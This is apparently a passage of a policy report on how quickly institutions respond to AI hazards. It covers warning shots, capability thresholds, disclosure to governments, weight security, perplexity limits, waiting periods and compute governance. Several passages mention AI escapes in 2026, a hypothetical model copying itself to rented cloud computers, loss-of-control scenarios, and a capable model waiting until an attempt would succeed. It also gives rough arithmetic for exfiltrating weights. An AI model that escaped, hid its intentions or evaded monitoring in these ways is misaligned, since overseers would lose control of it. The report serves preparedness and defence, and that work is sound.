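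Visible harm can prompt a response where other evidence has not. In December, the FAA had an estimate of 15 crashes, but it grounded the aircraft only after people had seen a second one. The deaths at the refinery stopped sales within months, whereas slow poisoning of the general public went on for half a century. The scientists who paused DNA experiments and the companies that fixed Spectre and Meltdown acted without visible harm, but in both cases experts could explain the danger to other experts who had the power to act.

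An AI developer whose model misbehaves during internal use is in a position like the FAA's, because it can stop the activity at once by itself. Misuse of a downloadable model is closer to the ozone problem, because no single government can deal with it, but it involves persuading far more people than there were CFC manufacturers.

### Whether a warning shot would produce a response

The Boeing and ozone cases give some reason to hope that a limited AI disaster will make governments act before a worse one. International responses to nuclear accidents have varied. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident on 26 April 1986, countries had adopted two binding conventions, one on notifying each other of accidents and one on emergency help. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the United States reformed its safety rules, but countries did not agree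 on a treaty. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led only to a non-binding plan.

Five conditions seem to help turn a shock into an agreement: a trusted international institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and a ready solution. Chernobyl met most of these conditions. Its fallout reached many countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts, lawyers who could draft a treaty, and members from both Cold War blocs. COVID-19 also spread across borders, but governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. They began work on a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and adopted it in May 2025 without the United States. The agreement has no direct enforcement powers.

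These conditions are plausible, but a handful of cases can't test them properly. Five yes-or-no conditions can occur in 32 combinations, and the history above covers only a few. The ozone case also suggests that a clear cause isn't necessary, since governments signed the treaty while scientists still disagreed about what caused the hole. Political interests can also change quickly. The Reagan administration was generally hostile to regulation, but Benedick (2005) told senators that Reagan was the first head of state to endorse the treaty and that the Senate ratified it unanimously.

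A quick response can also leave the harder problem unsolved. The two Chernobyl conventions covered what countries should do after an accident, which was easier to agree on than how to run a reactor. A binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994.

An AI disaster would persuade governments to restrain AI development only if it also happened early enough, came suddenly, surprised people and made a strong impression. People would have to blame AI and want less of it, rather than more AI for defence, and somebody would need to have a workable policy ready.

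A pandemic that began with AI-assisted research would be sudden and shocking, but investigators might never trace it to an AI model, and governments would probably want AI to help develop treatments. An attack on water or electricity supplies might be easier to trace, but people have expected such attacks for years and could gradually get used to them. The victims would also have good reason to buy AI for defence. A military success achieved with AI might impress a government and lead it to spend more on it.

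This makes it quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an adequate response. Still, a long list of conditions can make success look less likely than it is. If an event has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of seven conditions, the chance that it meets them all is 21%. With five such events, independent of each other, the chance that at least one meets them all is 69%. In reality the events aren't independent. Each disappointing response may make the next one weaker, and an event late in the series may come too late to help.

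*Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, is more pessimistic. It accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Their main argument is that a superintelligent AI wouldn't act clumsily enough for people to stop it. Any AI disaster that leaves people able to respond would therefore almost certainly come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong conclusion. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

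MIRI also doubts that people respond well to shocks. Before COVID-19, some biologists had warned about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The pandemic might have started in a laboratory, and that possibility alone looked like a perfect reason to stop such work, but in August 2025 the research was continuing with few restrictions worldwide. MIRI expects AI companies to learn less from accidents than NASA did from the fatal Apollo 1 fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and change the design, whereas AI developers usually train the bad behaviour away without knowing exactly what produced it.

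The paper describes the reaction to earlier warning signs as a collective shrug. OpenAI's training pauses and the kill-switch bill in Congress were a stronger reaction in 2026, but the bill wouldn't cover a repeat of the break-in that prompted it. The bill is closer to the paper's other prediction, that people may respond to a warning without addressing the problem it revealed.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that people recognise an AI disaster as a warning only if they already know what such an event would mean. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation. Elmore therefore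 wants campaigners to explain what such an event would mean before one happens.

A comment on Elmore's post quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that a near miss can always pass for a minor bug because, by definition, nothing terrible happened. Reading an incident as a minor bug and reading it as a near miss can both be partly right. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible share of incidents that turn into disasters, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. After ten incidents without a disaster, the chance that the next one is a disaster is 1 in 12, or about 8%. They could reasonably find that reassuring about any single incident. But the chance of at least one disaster in the next ten is still 48%, so someone who expects many more incidents has good reason to worry.

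Another commenter thinks accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can study a real failure in detail, as air-crash investigators do. Engineers can learn this way without a public outcry. The tests that OpenAI built from its agents' early failures, for example, would have been worthwhile even if nobody outside the company had heard about them. But the accident must be small enough to survive, and the developer must be willing to investigate it honestly.

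Preparation can change the outcome, which is the best reply to the pessimists. The Vienna Convention was ready two months before the ozone hole became public, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for almost 30 years when Chernobyl exploded. MIRI largely accepts this, and gives the example of American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government and used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. The example also shows the danger, since a shock helps whoever has a plan ready, even if the plan is bad.

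Both sides therefore want people to prepare now. They differ more over whether it is safe to delay burdensome restrictions until something goes wrong, which depends on whether AI systems will fail in limited ways before they can fail catastrophically. Developers replace their models often, and the models' abilities are uneven, so a model might attempt something it can't finish. The escapes of 2026 confirm that limited failures happen. They are much weaker evidence about a more capable model that could recognise when an attempt would fail and wait instead.

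### Limits of the comparison

The six hazards are a poor sample because they are all famous. People study the Montreal Protocol because it worked and leaded petrol because the response was so slow. A medicine that a regulator withdraws within a week is soon forgotten, and a hazard that nobody has recognised can't appear in any table. DeSombre (2000), in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, describes it as "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular", which is a reason not to treat that treaty as typical. The range from four and a half months to 99 years therefore gives little idea of how long a response usually takes.

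The results also depend on which event is treated as the first evidence. The ozone treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning but only 28 months after the report of the ozone hole. A writer can therefore choose a starting date that makes governments look slow or one that makes them look responsive to clear evidence. Lead times for AI similarly depend on whether they are measured from a forecast, a first test result or a first incident.

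Most past hazards didn't become more capable while people were deciding what to do. A CFC molecule was no more destructive in 1987 than in 1974, although the atmosphere contained many more of them. If the time horizons of AI models continue to double every 3.6 months, they will grow 2.3-fold in 135 days, the time between the first Boeing crash and the American grounding, and 3.9-fold in 216 days, the time the response to Spectre and Meltdown took. COVID-19 is the closest match to AI, because infections multiplied within days and the virus later evolved into new variants. A few weeks of hesitation also did more damage with COVID-19 than with any of the other hazards.

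Of these hazards, only the flaws in computer processors had attackers who would deliberately look for a way around the response. AI misuse is closer to that case than to ozone depletion, because a criminal who loses access to one AI model can try another.

Finally, people could stop or reverse most of these hazards. Regulators could ground every 737 MAX, and refineries could stop adding lead to gasoline. Nobody could recover the CFCs already in the air, but they break down over decades. According to WMO, by 2025 the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere had fallen about a third of the way from its peak to its level before the ozone hole. Copies of a model's weights, by contrast, don't break down. An old model's hacking ability may become less dangerous as people fix the flaws it can find, but its advice on making a known virus will stay useful for as long as the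 virus can infect people.

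## Ways to gain time

Most measures AI companies adopted in 2026 gain days or weeks. Gaining years would probably take an agreement between rival countries. The margin improves if evidence comes sooner, people respond faster, or harm becomes possible later, but a measure that helps in one of these ways can hurt in another.

### Setting the alarm early

A company that sets its threshold at the level where a model becomes dangerous will be late by its whole response time. If that level is 100 points on some scale, models gain one point a month, and a response takes six months, the company has to set its threshold at 94 to respond in time.

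Tests are also imprecise. If their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, a threshold of 94 will miss a model that is really at 94 half the time. To catch that model 95% of the time, the threshold has to be

94 − 1.645 × 2 ≈ 90.7.

The lower threshold causes more false alarms. A model at 90 is ten months from danger, so its developer could wait another four months before responding. A threshold of 94 would set off the alarm for this model about 2% of the time, and a threshold of 90.7 would do so 36% of the time. Averaging four independent tests reduces this problem by halving the measurement error. This allows a threshold of 92.4, which the model at 90 would set off only 1% of the time.

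Faster progress uses up the buffer. If models start gaining two points a month, a model at 90.7 is less than five months from danger, so the six-month response comes too late. The threshold should then be 84.7. Progress between tests also uses up the buffer. Anthropic's safety policy originally required tests every three months, or sooner if effective training computation had grown fourfold. A model gaining two points a month could gain six points between quarterly tests.

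Training computation can give even earlier warning, because a developer has to assemble the chips before it has a model to test. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that governments could prepare for advances while bigger training runs predictably produced better models. That link has weakened because developers now get much of their improvement in other ways. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) used 90% to 99% of all training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. More recently, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score at building attacks without any new pretraining, so monitoring pretraining computation would have missed the improvement.

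Even when pretraining improves a model predictably, its specific abilities are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* examines this problem using five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests. An alarm based on forecasts therefore needs a wider margin for error than one based on tests of a finished model, and it will raise more false alarms.

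An early threshold is useful only if somebody notices when a model crosses it. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic may have been nearly four months late in announcing that it had met its threshold for automated research.

### Deciding in advance

A company can also save time by deciding in advance how it will respond to a dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky made the case for this in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company might commit, for example, that if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, it must have safeguards that prevent users from getting such help. People who disagree about when a model will have this ability can still agree on what should happen if it does.

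In the worked example, the response took six months, including one and a half months to decide, and came a month late. Making the decision in advance would change the margin from −1 month to +0.5 months, provided nothing else was holding up the response.

OpenAI's quick response to Astra and Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 are good evidence that such commitments can work, because both companies had decided in advance what a model of that kind would require.

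Most of these commitments are still voluntary. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. They also expect commercial pressure to override voluntary restraint. California's SB 53 helps a little, since the state can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. But the developer writes that framework, so the law may reward vague promises.

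### Telling governments before release

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers report evidence of dangerous abilities to a government coordinator, which would pass it on to the agencies that can prepare defences. Researchers similarly report software flaws before publishing them.

The Mythos case suggests how much time this could save. The Five Eyes warning came 77 days after Anthropic's public announcement. If all five governments had learned of the model when Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February, and had still needed 77 days, they would have published the warning on 12 May instead of in late June. That saving is an upper limit, because Anthropic may not have known on the first day how capable the model was.

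*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law with five principles, the first of which is risk assessment. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model when they start training it and again when they start using it internally, according to a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Amodei also welcomes American steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which could carry warnings that no domestic law requires anyone to send abroad.

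Early disclosure is risky because a leak becomes more likely as more people learn of an unreleased capability, and because a government may react badly. The June export-control order gave companies a reason to say less. A coordinator would need technical staff who can judge a report, and rules on what the government may do with it. Without these, companies will keep waiting until they are certain before they report.

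### Preparing without a forecast

Once a government has a warning, it still needs to know who should act. Officials usually prepare for the dangers they consider most likely, which can leave them badly unprepared for others. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials didn't plan for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, which people without symptoms also spread.

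One alternative is to ask what a state must be able to do in many different crises. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers, for example, who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power would that agency need to shut the computers down? Officials can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

The method starts with four kinds of danger: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and the concentration of power. For each, planners write eight scenarios, one for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended. They then list abilities, each with an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, they ask whether an ability applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. Finally, they score the ability's effectiveness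 and side effects.

A pilot study rated 13 of the 65 abilities on its list. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities decisive enough to stop a crisis, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models in 32%. If these rankings hold up, a government could start on mobilisation and joint action before settling how much risk it is willing to accept.

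Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated abilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. The pilot also suggested that existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or computer emergency at short notice, but were much less ready for a loss of control.

These figures are very weak evidence. The researchers did the rating themselves, nobody rated an ability more than twice, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the results as tentative. Still, the exercise requires little besides staff time. Australia lost more than a day in September because OpenAI's warning about Medicare went to an inbox for public tips, and even a brief exercise might have exposed that problem.

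### Keeping the capability from spreading

Giving some defenders a model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, lets them start work sooner, while everyone outside the programme has to wait. It doesn't delay attackers in getting something similar.

Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders more time. Z.ai's planned two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was about a tenth of the time between the Mythos announcement and the scheduled release. At their average rate, open-source maintainers would fix about 45 of the thousands of flaws reported to them in those two weeks. Users could make more progress by installing fixes that are already available. If installing a fix takes 56 days on average, 22% of the machines that still need an available fix would get it within two weeks.

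The delay would have been more useful if outside testers had been testing the model during it. CAISI published its assessment about 20 days after the scheduled release. If CAISI had received the model when Z.ai announced it and had needed the same 20 days, the assessment would still have appeared six days after the weights. A month's delay with early access for testers would have let defenders read the assessment before Z.ai released the weights. Z.ai would have had to wait two more weeks, and so would defenders who wanted to use the model themselves.

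These measures don't help if somebody steals the model's weights. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which a thief could copy in a little over two hours on a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one gigabyte an hour, copying the weights takes about six weeks, and the developer may detect the theft in that time. A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025.

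Security matters more when other measures lengthen the window. If the chance of theft is 5% a month, it adds up to 21% over the 143 days that defenders had before GLM-5.3, and 46% over a year. At 1% a month, the figures are 5% and 11%. A company that delays a release for a year without improving its security could lose most of the time it hoped to gain.

### Limits on how capable models become

In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have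 to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal does suggest a measure, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gives a probability of one half to each token that actually comes next has a perplexity of 2.

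OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this measure a week earlier. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Such a measure could warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

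Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but raised three objections. The first is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

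His second objection is that a developer could cheat by changing its training to make the number worse without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds Anthropic's point that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

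Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because it depends on how a model splits words into tokens. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16, but one splits the word into two tokens and the other into four. Their perplexities are then 4 and 2, though they predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike the measure, but calculating perplexity per character instead of per token would fix this problem.

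Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI's Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements and had acknowledged that it misses advances outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) sensibly conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing down, and harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic already publishes some figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

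### Waiting before using a new model for research

Amodei's main proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may lengthen it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It has also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

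A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research v times as fast, waiting w days costs

w × (1 − 1/v) days.

With w = 14, the delay is 2.8 days if v = 1.25 and 7 days if v = 2. The rule therefore causes little delay when new models add little to research, and more when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development.

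The AI Futures Project modelled these measures in more detail. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would gain only two or three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

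Even five months is less than half the time California took to put SB 53 into effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a decisive level of ability. Six 14-day waits would delay progress by at most 12 weeks, if all research stopped during them. By the formula, the delay would be 17 days if each model made research 25% faster.

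Lifland is more welcoming, partly because companies would get practice slowing down, but he disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. It favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the pause to negotiate with China. If the negotiations failed, it would have the United States resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

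How long the slowdown should last depends on when researchers will learn to align much more capable models, and nobody can currently show when that will be. If Amodei is right, a pause of years would needlessly postpone medical and other benefits, but if the AI Futures Project is right, a few extra months won't be enough.

### Handing the lead to rivals

The usual objection to slowing down is that somebody less careful will build powerful AI first. Altman and Brockman want shared limits for this reason, and say OpenAI's training pause in September hurt its competitive position. Amodei says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But according to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls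 on chips.

A company that slows down alone can't postpone a danger by longer than its lead, because the next developer will then reach the dangerous level anyway. A company with a five-month lead would use it up in ten months at half speed or 25 months at four-fifths speed. That lead would easily cover a 14-day wait but not a slowdown of several years.

The effect on misuse depends on which developers slow down. In the earlier example, the leader was 12 months from a dangerous ability and the developer that would publish its weights was 17 months from it, a window of five months. If only the leader slows down by a sixth, it gets there after 14.4 months and the window shrinks to 2.6 months, because the first evidence comes later but the public release doesn't. In practice, followers that copy the leader's methods would slow down somewhat too, so the window might shrink less. If both developers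 slow down by a sixth, the window grows to six months and the release comes 3.4 months later.

A slowdown by the leading company alone therefore makes most sense as protection against what a model might do inside that company. Against misuse, the leader would help defenders more by telling them early what it has found and by delaying the release instead of the discovery. A slowdown that includes its rivals helps with both risks, but it needs an international agreement, and the pandemic agreement took more than three years.

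### Options that expire

An agreement may also become harder to enforce the longer governments wait. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development even if they later wanted to. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt, but his analysis would also apply to a government that only wanted to slow development.

The plan Barnett considers would ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computation. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, check that nobody used them for forbidden training, and restrict research that makes such training cheaper. Barnett lists 15 developments that could defeat this plan and rates how reversible each is.

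| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new approaches, including longer reasoning at the time of use; creating a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; power shifting to more countries |
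| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

Releasing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible step, since nobody can collect the copies. Barnett argues that even creating a dangerous model may be irreversible. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and nobody can yet prove to a rival government that all of them have been deleted. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few, so inspectors would have to watch far more sites once the model exists.

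If he is right, a threshold based on tests of a finished model can come too late to prevent the worst dangers. Governments would have to act before training, when forecasts of specific abilities are least reliable.

People can't unlearn better training methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today could be trained in the same time on 1,000 chips in about four years. At the faster rate, this would be possible in just over one year.

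Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can see the point of no return in advance. Uncertainty alone doesn't settle how early, however, since the same argument would have applied ten years ago. Let q be the probability that governments will later want to restrain AI, d the probability that waiting destroys their ability to do so, V the harm that this ability would prevent, and c the cost of preserving it. Acting now is worthwhile if

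q × d × V > c.

If q is 20% and d is 30%, V has to be about 17 times c. Keeping records of large chip stockpiles, requiring companies to report dangerous abilities, and protecting whistleblowers should pass this test easily. They cost little, governments can repeal them, and they are useful even if nobody restricts training.

Some other recommendations are harder to justify. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing from large data centres. That makes chips easier to track but also gives more power to large technology companies, and he lists the influence of AI companies as one of the threats to restraint. Export controls on chipmaking equipment keep production concentrated, but they may damage the trust with China that his plan requires. He points to arms-control treaties in which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections despite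 deep distrust, so the controls and the plan aren't necessarily incompatible.

Governments could put expiry dates on the more burdensome controls and renew them only if the evidence still supports them. The American rules on recombinant DNA started strict and became looser as experience accumulated. A government that publishes a dangerous model's weights, or lets a company do so, can't correct its mistake in the same way.
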